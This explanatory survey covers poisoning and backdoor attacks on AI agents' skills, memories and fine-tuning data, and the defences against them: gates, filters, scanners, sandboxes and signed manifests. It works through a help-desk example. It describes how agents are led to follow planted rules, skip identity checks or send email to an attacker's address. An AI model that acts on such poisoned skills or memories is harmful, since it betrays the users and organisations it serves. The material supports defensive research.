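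In tests with one evolver and batches of 30 records, one attacker record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21, and three succeeded in all 25. Three records still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the batch grew to 100. Fine-tuning research has similarly found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but there the number is dozens or hundreds rather than two or three. An evolver draws conclusions from the records it reads, so it can turn a pattern that appears twice into a rule.

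An attack using a single record in a batch of 100 failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to show that a larger batch protects against a lone record. If the true success rate were 20 per cent, as it was in batches of 30, all five trials would still fail about one time in three.

The researchers also varied how the records presented the behaviour. The behaviour entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at one point in otherwise clean evidence, in 11 when they scattered it across records without a clear purpose, and in every trial when the records connected it to the outcome of the task. This is good evidence that attribution is a separate hurdle from getting a record into the batch.

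The 91 per cent figure needs two qualifications. First, it describes what the evolver wrote, and a later agent might never load the skill or might refuse to follow it. Schmotz and colleagues found that refusal rates differed widely between models. Second, Chen and colleagues switched off SkillClaw's optional judge of session quality and its optional check on new skills before publication. They argue, reasonably, that these assess quality and not the trustworthiness of the source. But a careful operator would have them on, and nobody knows how far the figure would then fall.

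An agent with the poisoned skill fully solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 without any skill, so an operator who judged the skill by its usefulness might well have kept it.

### Asking for independent witnesses

Because the attack depends on repetition, Chen and colleagues suggest checking who is repeating the behaviour. Their pilot defence promotes a behaviour into a skill only if at least three users support it and their records fall into at least three distinct clusters. It rejects a behaviour if one source supplies most of the support, and it penalises records with very similar wording. In one test, the defence blocked all 25 poisoned candidates and accepted the one harmless candidate the researchers tried.

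The gate is a sound idea, but the test was easy because all 25 attacks came from a single cluster, which is the case the gate is designed to stop. The researchers also assumed that records had already been matched to the behaviours they supported, which is hard to do when people describe the same step in different words. The test included only one harmless candidate, so we can infer almost nothing about the false-positive rate. For example, a rule that requires three users would always reject a useful lesson known only to the two people in the Lisbon office.

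Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one person with several accounts can imitate several people. This matters less where accounts are hard to get. Anyone can register ten accounts on a public service, but each account at the help desk belongs to a member of staff, so an attacker there would need accomplices or stolen passwords. The gate is therefore probably more useful inside a company than on an open platform.

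Repeated learning could weaken it further. Once honest employees' agents follow a poisoned skill, their trajectories will seem to provide independent support for it, even though all of that support comes from the original three records. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but ran only one round of learning. To guard against it, a system would have to record which version of a skill an agent was using when it produced each trajectory.

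### An attacker who only submits tasks

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) gives the attacker less access and traces the attack further. The attacker can't write or edit records and can only submit tasks, like any other user. He words the tasks so that the agent performs an extra action whenever a trigger is present. The evolver then learns this rule from the agent's own trajectories.

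The researchers tested the finished skills on new tasks, half of which contained the trigger. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent both solved the task and performed the extra action. Across two learning systems and four models, attack success averaged between 46 and 71 per cent. Skills that evolved from clean tasks never produced the action. With the weakest model, the attack succeeded 46 and 51 per cent of the time on the two systems, nearly as often as when the rule was inserted into the skill by hand (52 per cent).

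Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger models amplify the attack. But they count an attack as successful only if the agent also solves the task, and much of the difference arises because stronger models solve more tasks. Among triggered tasks that the agents solved, the extra action appeared in 80 to 100 per cent of cases, including 91 and 98 per cent for the weakest model. The backdoor was therefore more reliable, and less dependent on model strength, than the headline figures suggest.

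One of the two systems, *SkillOpt* by Yang, Gong and colleagues, already had a kind of admission gate. It trains a skill while the agent itself stays frozen, and it tests each revision on held-out tasks before keeping it. The backdoor still got in, presumably because an agent that solves the task and quietly does something extra gets the same score.

In the main experiment, 20 of the 40 trajectories in each batch contained the trigger, a far larger share than in the study by Chen and colleagues. When only five contained it, the attack still succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The success rate stayed between 42 and 47 per cent after up to five further updates on harmless tasks, with no steady decline. Replacing the model with a version built to enforce safety policies lowered the success rate from 54 to 43 per cent for a small model but raised it from 48 to 52 per cent for a larger one.

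The extra actions were harmless, such as adding an audit entry to an answer or writing a code into a spreadsheet cell. Luo and colleagues are concerned with harmful actions, such as changing the account number on an invoice, which a model may be more likely to refuse. The experiment shows that a conditional rule in requests can become part of a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about how often a harmful rule would do so.

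### Learning the wrong lesson from true records

A cautious operator might let the evolver learn only from tasks that agents had completed correctly. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets this safeguard. The attacker picks genuine successes in which some behaviour was right for the circumstances, and leads the evolver to turn it into a general rule. For example, a help-desk assistant may properly skip the online identity check when a technician has already looked at the employee's badge. A skill distilled from 15 such tickets might tell the assistant to skip the check without mentioning the badge, even though every ticket was true.

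The attack succeeded 95.71 per cent of the time in its best setting, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and between 18 and 74 per cent of the time in the other five combinations of task and learning system. In the best setting, the task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Accuracy fell from 79 to 4 per cent, where guessing would get about half right, so any routine test would reveal such a skill. On a programming task in the other learning system, the attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time and accuracy fell only from 54 to 44 per cent, which an operator might attribute to chance.

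This attacker also has more power than "successful experiences" suggests, because he chooses the records the evolver learns from and attaches notes explaining how the behaviour led to success. Much of the damage came from the notes. On a test of logical inference, the full attack cut accuracy from 94 to 24 per cent, but without the notes accuracy was 96 per cent. An ordinary employee who files truthful tickets is therefore a much smaller threat than the person who selects and annotates them. An evolver that ignored contributors' explanations would be harder to mislead in this way.

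Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack by Chen and colleagues, and their results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. In a preliminary test, all 18 attempts failed to plant the complete behaviour. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts made on it, although Chen and colleagues had succeeded there in 61.5 per cent of trials. Yet in the main comparison the same attack reached 94 per cent on the sentence task, only two points behind SkillPoison. The two teams used different tasks, target behaviours and definitions of success. Vulnerability seems to depend too much on these details for a single percentage to describe how vulnerable a learning system is.

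### How extraction hides the evidence

Poisoned records that look suspicious can produce skills that do not. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran SkillX on 65 poisoned trajectories that described harmful actions as routine work. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5 per cent of the trajectories as malicious, but 11.4 per cent of the 264 skills that SkillX produced from them.

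The drop is real but probably smaller than it looks, because one percentage counts trajectories and the other counts skills. Each trajectory became about four skills, and some may describe only harmless parts of the task, which the judge would be right to pass. Anything2Skill, the other system in the study, allows a fairer comparison because it produced roughly one skill for each trajectory it used. Detection with this system fell from 100 per cent to 44 per cent in one test and 27 per cent in another, which is still a serious loss for an operator who inspects only the finished skill.

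Labels strongly influenced the judge. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 11 (36.7 per cent) when it saw only their contents, and 3 (10 per cent) when it also saw their reassuring names and descriptions. A reviewer can apply this by reading a skill's contents before its name and description.

The study's other prominent figure, that 80 per cent of attacks still worked after the poisoned records were deleted, rests on 25 tasks. Ten of them led the system to select a skill that the detectors flagged as harmful, and after the researchers deleted the source trajectories, eight did. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. The exact rate hardly matters, because SkillX stores skills separately from trajectories, so deleting the trajectories left the skills untouched. The drop from ten to eight may simply be chance. The help desk would be in the same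 position if it deleted a dishonest employee's tickets but kept the password skill they had produced.

Ying and colleagues measured which skills the system selected and how the detectors classified them, but no agent acted on a live service. In their larger test, the system selected a harmful skill for 56 per cent of 32 relevant tasks, but 305 of the 356 skills in the library came from poisoned trajectories. A company with one bad skill among a hundred would see a very different rate. All the results come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, which did the extracting, selecting and judging.

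They also tested two defences on 15 tasks. Reviewing skills at extraction blocked 9 per cent of the poisoned ones and left one task in 15 affected. Monitoring the agent for risky actions as it worked stopped every attack. When both defences were used, two attacks got through, apparently because the review removed some skills and the system picked others whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. The numbers are very small, but they are a reason to test checks together rather than one at a time.

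The percentages from the four studies can't rank the attacks, because each team gave the attacker different powers and counted success differently.

| Study | Attacker's share | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 of 30 records | The behaviour appears in the skill's text | 91% on SkillClaw, 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
| Luo and colleagues | 20 of 40 records | The agent solves the task and adds the unwanted action | 46–71% |
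| Zhang and colleagues | All 15 records | The skill causes the intended kind of error | 18–96% |
| Ying and colleagues | 305 of 356 skills | The system selects a skill that detectors consider harmful | 56% on SkillX |

### Poisoned memories

Poisoning an agent through its memory takes fewer steps, because the agent can save a stranger's claim without first deciding that it is a useful general lesson. For the attack to work, the claim must still enter memory and survive any summarising, and the agent must later retrieve it at the right moment and act on it.

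Two attacks from 2025 show how this can happen. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MINJA, in which the attacker only converses with the agent and leads it to write the malicious memory itself. MemoryGraft plants records of supposedly successful procedures, which the agent later imitates on similar tasks without any special trigger. The survey also explains that deleting a bad memory may not get rid of it, because the agent may already have copied its content into summaries, search indexes and lessons, much as an evolver copies a trajectory into a skill.

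In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) study GhostWriter, an attack that arrives in an email or calendar invitation, so the attacker never talks to the agent. For example, a message claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address, and when its owner asks it days later to write to that colleague, it sends the email to the attacker.

They tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each running with four different models. The poisoned content entered memory about 98 per cent of the time, because most of these systems save nearly everything. Once stored, it steered the agent's behaviour about 60 per cent of the time on average. Mem0 and ExpeL, the two systems that rewrite incoming text before storing it, sometimes removed the poison in the process. But rewriting can also disguise an attack, and it is not a reliable defence. The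 agents' memories covered only one simulated working week, so there were few other entries for the agent to retrieve instead of the poisoned one. In a memory built up over years, the agent might not retrieve the poisoned entry unless the attacker had worded it to match likely requests.

Requiring several witnesses wouldn't work well here, because an honest change of address usually arrives once, from one person. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, therefore checks where an entry came from and what it could do. Its policy for saving memories has three levels of strictness, and an optional screen checks memories again when the agent retrieves them, which makes six configurations.

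The loosest policy asks a language model whether an entry is worth keeping. The middle one asks it for four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness *u*, trustworthiness *r*, type *t* (1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details, 0 for a plain fact) and origin *o* (1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email). Ordinary code then computes

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

and admits the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. An instruction in a stranger's email gets a *V* of 1 × 0.8, or 0.8, and the policy rejects it however useful it seems.

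But the false change of address would probably get through. As contact details from the same stranger, it has a *V* of only 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If the model considers it essential and completely untrustworthy, *U* is 0.6, which is enough. The formula treats contact details as nearly harmless, but they are among the most dangerous things an assistant that sends email can store. The strictest policy handles this better, using a seven-item checklist that includes whether the entry could do harm, for instance by redirecting messages. It rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 on that item, whatever the other scores are. A second language model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first.

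Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while the agents remained useful. The same team designed the attack, the defence and the test of usefulness, so an independent trial would be more convincing. AM-Sentry also depends on a language model's scores, which is a weakness because the model must read the attacker's text to score it. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes adding fixed rules about authority that apply whatever risk score an entry receives. Under such a rule, the help desk could refuse every change of address that arrives by outside email until someone confirms it with the colleague concerned.

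## Can inspecting a pack's contents reveal the poison?

Inspection can reveal poison that looks unusual, such as a strange trigger word or a script that steals passwords. It often fails when every training example looks harmless on its own, or when a skill contains harmful instructions written in ordinary sentences. Most high detection rates come from tests in which researchers planted a kind of poison that the detector was suited to find.

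The help desk can read everything in its Monday pack except the adapter, whose weights it has to check with the detectors described earlier. But one person reading an example a minute would take about four weeks to get through the 10,000 training examples, so the company needs software to narrow them down. The software can look for outliers, estimate each example's effect on the model, or have a language model read the examples.

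### Looking for outliers

The oldest filters look for examples that differ from the rest, on the assumption that most of the data is clean and the poison is measurably different. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on simple classifiers. Attacks designed for maximum damage were easy to filter because their examples were unlike any genuine ones. Attacks that kept genuine inputs and changed only the labels were much harder to detect. They did less damage than the first kind to a classifier without a filter, but more to one with a filter. In a help-desk pack, the equivalent would be a real employee's question paired with a wrong answer.

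Later methods compare examples by their activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, finds the direction *v* in which the activations vary most. It then gives each example the score

*sᵢ* = ((*aᵢ* − *ā*) · *v*)²

where *aᵢ* is the example's activations and *ā* is the average, and removes the examples with the highest scores. The reasoning is that a shared trigger pushes all the poisoned examples in the same direction. Activation clustering, from the same year, sorts the activations into two groups and treats the smaller one as possible poison. Both methods need enough poisoned examples to form a pattern, but not so many that they outnumber the clean ones.

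Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this problem by scoring each example separately. They compute the gradient that the example would produce in the model's last layer, take its 16 largest singular values, and calculate

*H̄* = *H* / ln 16

where *H* is their entropy, which the 20-number adapter detector also uses. The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength, 0.25 if two share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones. (Poisoned adapters had lower entropy than clean ones, but an adapter is the result of a whole training run, not of one example.)

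GradSentry caught every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, and the backdoor never worked in the models trained on the remaining data. On three of the four datasets, about 5 per cent or less of the examples it flagged were clean, but the reported scores imply that 42 to 46 per cent were clean on the fourth, WebQA. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the help desk could check its pack in under ten minutes.

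An earlier method, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on WebQA, but the backdoor still failed. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to work. A filter only has to leave fewer than that minimum, although the operator won't know what the minimum is.

Every attack in these tests added the same sort of link to the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues think poisoned examples score higher because each one teaches the model both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. Answer length may explain much of the difference instead. Their gradient sums one term for each token the model learns to produce, so a one-word answer gives a gradient with a single direction. Most answers in the datasets are short, and the poison added a whole clause to them. If the filter is really detecting length, it would be of little use at the help desk,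 where clean answers may be several paragraphs long.

### Estimating each example's effect

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also proposed a defence called reject on negative impact. It trains the model with and without an example, and discards the example if including it makes the model less accurate. Paudice and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and can give misleading results when the dataset is small. Testing the help desk's 10,000 examples would take more than a year if each training run took an hour. The defence also works only if poison lowers accuracy, which a well-made backdoor doesn't do.

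Influence functions estimate an example's effect without retraining. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes them as measuring how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Apart from its sign, which varies by convention, the estimate is

influence = *gₜ* · *H*⁻¹*gₓ*

Here *gₓ* is the gradient of the training example, and *gₜ* is the gradient of the behaviour the defender wants to explain. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

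*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses the gradients from the last four blocks of layers and checks whether an example's gradient points the same way as those of harmful answers. If it does, training on the example should push the model towards such answers. The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

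They tested it on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to produce emergent misalignment, and on a matching set of secure code. A randomly chosen insecure example outranked a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model, which is only slightly better than guessing. The harmful answers used for comparison came from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, so this test resembles investigating an incident more than inspecting a pack beforehand.

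Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20 per cent of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers, about 188,000 in all. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack on their safety training fell by up to 22 per cent, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. The filter also did better than a language model acting as reviewer. But removing so many examples is a blunt measure, and nobody had deliberately poisoned this dataset.

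Harmful effects can come from examples that no reviewer would object to. In a 2024 study cited by Reddy and colleagues, He and others used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

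These methods are hard to evaluate on a real pack because nobody has a list of the bad examples in it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses the usual workaround of mixing a small set of known poison into a large clean set. Researchers can then score a detector, but only on behaviours they have already thought of.

### Screening for traits and concepts

Persona vectors estimate how an example would affect a model's character. Researchers collect a model's activations when it displays a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *v*, that represents the trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this direction can also flag training data through a projection difference:

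*d* = (*a*ₓ − *a*₀) · *v*

The activations for the training example are *a*ₓ, and those for the base model's own behaviour are *a*₀. A high value means the example shows more of the trait than the base model would by itself, so training on it would probably strengthen the trait. According to the book, this can catch examples that language-model filters miss. The defender must still choose which trait to check. The help desk could build a vector for leniency about identity checks, but might not think to build one for recommending a particular laptop supplier.

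*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the data, specifically preference data, in which each question has a better and a worse answer. The method breaks activations down into recognisable concepts and tests which concepts appear significantly more often in the preferred answers. This gives reviewers a short list of what the data seems to reward. On Dolci, a widely used public dataset, the method drew attention to a problem nobody had planted: training on the data made the model easier to talk out of its safety rules.

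They also rewrote 5 per cent of the data to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality. For these broad traits, removing the affected tokens was less reliable than the other remedies they tried, such as adjusting the reward. A broad trait presumably leaves a little evidence in many places rather than in a few words that a filter can cut. The researchers knew which traits they had planted, so the experiment tested whether they could suppress a known trait, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

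### What a language model can read

A language model can read all 10,000 examples in the pack and look for suspicious ones. This method depends on the harm being visible in the text, and works well when it is. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a standard backdoor with an unusual trigger word. The model caught every poisoned example but also flagged 6 per cent of the clean ones, whereas a simple comparison of word frequencies caught all the poison with no false alarms. On another poisoned dataset, word frequencies revealed nothing, while a language model that knew what to look for found every poisoned example.

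On an ordinary clean dataset, the language model flagged 7.8 per cent of the examples. At that rate, a clean Monday pack would produce 780 false alarms, which would take a person about 13 hours to read at a minute each. The company could discard all 780 without reading them, but it might lose useful lessons about unusual tickets.

### When the data contains nothing suspicious

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and others reported in 2025, is a much harder case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. Software discards any output containing anything except numbers and separators, so a reviewer who read all the training data would see only numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on this data still becomes more likely to name the cat as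 its favourite animal.

The original effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. One proposed explanation is that models with the same starting weights share accidental associations, so a change that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. An attacker would therefore need to know which base model the help desk uses, but companies often publish this, and suppliers need to know it to make an adapter.

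Nief and colleagues also found that, in open models, the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It depended heavily on the system prompt. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves, using a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with the same prompt, but in 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

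The effect's fragility doesn't protect the help desk, because the effect was strongest when models were fine-tuned with LoRA and given the same system prompt in training and in service. The company uses LoRA because it is cheap, and it would naturally keep the same prompt. An attacker would still have to guess the rank, since preferences for different animals passed on best at different ranks. The attack might also fail at any rank, as the preference for dolphins didn't pass on at all.

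Phantom Transfer removes the need for a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues replaced the random numbers with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. They prompted the teacher to admire a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed favourable to it. The remaining answers look like plain, concise replies to everyday questions. Answers from Gemma-3, a Google model, still passed the preference on to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and to models from several other developers. The strength of the effect varied widely, and Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of relevant answers but Catholicism in only 12 per cent.

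They tested 11 defences, some unrealistically strong. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on data that had passed through each defence, named the target when asked for its favourite.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
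| Language model told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the same poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. The informed language model flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as an uninformed one flags in clean data. This is the most worrying result, because the informed model knew the target and the method and had seen examples. Paraphrasing considerably weakened the poison but did not reliably remove it. On this poisoned model, it cut the Reagan figure from 78 to 24 per cent and more than halved two of the other three, a larger effect than the marginal one Draganov and colleagues describe.

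The outlier methods had little chance in this test because, unless stated otherwise, the datasets contained only poisoned examples, with no clean majority to compare them with. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000. Because the attack used such high percentages, a supplier who writes the whole pack is a likelier attacker than an employee, as with emergent misalignment.

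Open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, passed on the preference much better than requests with few reasonable answers. Most help-desk questions are narrow, which leaves less room for a hidden signal. The experiments also planted only opinions. Nobody has shown that the same method could teach an assistant an action, such as skipping an identity check, and that may well be harder.

### Judging data by its source

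If the text of an example can't show whether it is safe, its origin may help. *WAPP* (2026) tests this approach on web application firewalls, which block malicious requests to websites. Its firewall learns from live traffic what normal input looks like in each form field and blocks everything else. An attacker can poison it by sending bad requests during the learning period, much as an employee could file misleading tickets.

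Learning from live traffic without a filter was very unsafe. A firewall trained on clean traffic blocked all ten attack inputs in a username field. When 0.2 per cent of the training traffic was malicious, the firewall let through 17 per cent of the attack inputs. It let through half at 0.5 per cent and all of them at 1 per cent.

WAPP therefore filters the traffic before learning from it, without needing a trusted clean sample to start from. It uses up to seven signals:

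- whether an existing firewall has flagged the request or repeatedly flagged its sender;
- whether the website accepted the request;
- whether requests came from at least 50 different internet addresses;
- whether there were at least 50 observations;
- whether they were spread over at least 12 hours;
- whether one address sent too many of them, an optional check that is normally off;
- whether a special character appeared in at least 90 per cent of the values in a field.

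Some of these signals remove single requests. Others stop the system from writing a rule until it has enough evidence, or restrict what the rule allows. On a test set with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, using all the signals raised resilience from 53 to 90 per cent. Resilience is 1 minus the harmonic mean of two failure rates. With all the signals on, the firewall let through 6 of 66 attacks (9.1 per cent), and one of its nine rules accepted at least one attack (11.1 per cent), giving a harmonic mean of 10 per cent. An older method for profiling web requests reached 62 per cent resilience.

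The rule about special characters, which does not depend on the source, was the most useful signal and the only one whose removal lowered the score. Counting addresses contributed very little. A simulated attacker who spread his requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours passed the source checks, but the character rule stopped him. The gate that Chen and colleagues proposed for skills counts independent users, so it has the same weakness as the source checks.

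The character rule also caused the system's main problem, which was rejecting legitimate input. In the poisoned username field, the full system blocked every attack but also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate names. In a free-text comment field, it rejected all 15 legitimate comments. On structured fields, it blocked only 2.2 per cent of legitimate requests. Training examples and memory notes are mostly free text, so *WAPP* gives limited support for filtering them this way. The method might suit the fixed-format parts of a pack, such as server addresses, if the thresholds were much lower.

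### Three ways to check a skill

Skills are easier to inspect than training data because they are short and people can read them. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners and found two main approaches. The first, pattern matching, searches the files for known warning signs, such as suspicious commands or web addresses. It is fast and consistent but detects only what its developers anticipated. The second uses a language model to judge whether the files are malicious. The model can detect an instruction that contradicts the skill's stated purpose but, like AM-Sentry, has to read the attacker's text. Several scanners combine the two approaches.

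Both approaches are static, meaning they inspect a skill without running it, and most static scanners miss disguised skills. Even when no one has disguised it, a skill distilled from poisoned trajectories can look cleaner than the trajectories.

In sandbox execution, the scanner has an agent use the skill in a sandbox and records what happens, rather than judging the skill by its appearance. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a commercial example, SandyClaw, which records network requests, file changes and attempts to read stored credentials.

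Ji and colleagues built their own sandbox, called SkillDetonate. When the skill requests a sensitive file, such as a private key, the sandbox supplies a labelled marker in place of the secret. It tracks this marker through files, programs and the agent's context, and raises an alarm if the marker reaches an outside address that the operator hasn't approved. It also raises an alarm if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the test, the agent follows those too.

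Tracking the marker mainly helps avoid flagging harmless skills. Many of them read a sensitive file or contact a server for good reasons, and only the marker shows whether the skill sent the secret to the server. Without tracking, the false-positive rate rose from 2 to 16 per cent, while detection hardly changed.

The table compares the three approaches on skills without added disguise. Cisco's scanner relies mainly on patterns, though it can also use a language model.

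| Method | Synthetic attacks caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64% | 99% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Language model as reviewer | 55% | 84% | 0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 98% | 88% | 2% | 153 seconds |

On real malicious skills, the pattern scanner did best. Real attackers often reuse the same malware and commands, as they did on ClawHub, and pattern matching is good at recognising those. But disguises barely affect SkillDetonate, which caught 97 per cent of the synthetic attacks and 87 per cent of the real ones, averaged over disguised and undisguised versions, with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. A sensible operator would run the pattern scanner first, because it needs little compute, and then use a sandbox to run any skills that pass.

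The 87 per cent detection rate may be too high for a real marketplace. Ji and colleagues started with 703 real malicious skills and left out 81 whose harmful effects they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. They argue that this makes the figure conservative, but that seems doubtful, because a sandbox is unlikely to detect an effect it can't reproduce. If SkillDetonate had been tested on all 703 skills and missed those 81, its detection rate would have been about 77 per cent.

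Most of its misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't carry it out. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* adds that an attacker could steer the agent away from the harmful step during a test. Models also differ widely in how often they follow malicious skills, so a clean result with one model is weak evidence about another. The help desk should therefore run the sandbox with the same model that its assistant uses.

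A sandbox like this also cannot detect bad advice, such as a sentence in the password skill that exempts senior managers from the identity check. Following that advice sends no secret off the machine and changes no file outside the permitted folders, so neither of SkillDetonate's rules applies.

### What a flag means in a large marketplace

One skill marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's release. Suppose 1 per cent of 40,000 skills are malicious, and SkillDetonate catches 87 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, as it did in the tests.

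| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 348 | 52 | 400 |
| Harmless | 792 | 38,808 | 39,600 |
| Total | 1,140 | 38,860 | 40,000 |

Of the 1,140 flags, 348 are correct, or about 31 per cent. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. If one skill in ten were malicious, as on ClawHub in early February 2026, about 83 per cent of the flags would be correct.

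The false-positive rate matters just as much, but the evidence for it is limited. Three of 150 harmless test skills raised alarms, and those 150 were three versions each of 50 originals. That result is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, the marketplace would have 2,376 false alarms, and only 13 per cent of its flags would be correct. Skills on a real marketplace may also contact more outside services than the test skills did, which could raise the rate further.

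A pass is more informative than a flag here. A skill that passes has about a 1 in 750 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. That reduction is useful for the help desk, which handles three skills a week, so someone can easily read any that are flagged. The marketplace has a harder job. If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, 1,140 flags will take 380 hours, and a reviewer who has found two false alarms for every real attack may start approving flagged skills too quickly.

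## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Provenance records can identify who produced the file and what they made it from. Neither shows that the contents are safe. For example, in July 2025 Amazon officially released a version of its AI coding assistant that contained a malicious prompt.

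Signatures are still worth having, because without them an attacker could swap a pack's files after a scanner or a reviewer had approved them.

### From publisher to help desk

Suppose a supplier has finished the six files in the help desk's Monday pack: the training examples, the adapter, three skills and the memory file. The supplier's software runs each file through SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Deleting the word "not" from the password skill would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as the original. The software lists the six hashes in the manifest, next to the pack's name and version.

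The hashes alone would reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the server could replace the files and the manifest together. So the supplier also signs the manifest, which protects all six files with one signature. The supplier keeps a private key secret and gives customers the matching public key. Its software combines the private key with the manifest's hash to make a signature that anyone with the public key can check. If an attacker alters a skill, it no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker updates the manifest to match, the manifest no longer matches the signature.

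The help desk must not get the public key from the same server as the pack, because an attacker there could supply his own key. Checking the file hashes is only part of the verification. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, describe a signed package that carries a professional report and its evidence. The files in their four test packages matched the hashes in the manifests, but they point out that matching hashes don't confirm who signed or approved the packages, and that a signature doesn't make every statement in a package true.

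### Four files and a sequence number

O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026), in *The OCUDU dApp Platform*, describe a fuller version of this scheme for add-on programs, some of them neural networks, that run inside 5G base stations. Each package has four files: the compiled program (the artifact), a manifest, a list of software components and a signature. The manifest contains the hashes of the program and the component list. In simplified form, the vendor computes

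signature = Sign(*k*, Hash(*M* ‖ *n*))

where *k* is the private key, *M* is the manifest, *n* is a release number that only goes up, and ‖ means joining the two together.

The sequence number, *n*, is needed because old signatures remain valid. Suppose pack 37 had a flaw in its password skill and pack 38 fixed it. An attacker could send the help desk pack 37 again, and every hash and signature would be correct. On the OCUDU platform, the operator sets a minimum number for each package, and the software rejects anything lower. The attacker can't relabel pack 37 as pack 46, because the vendor's signature covers the number.

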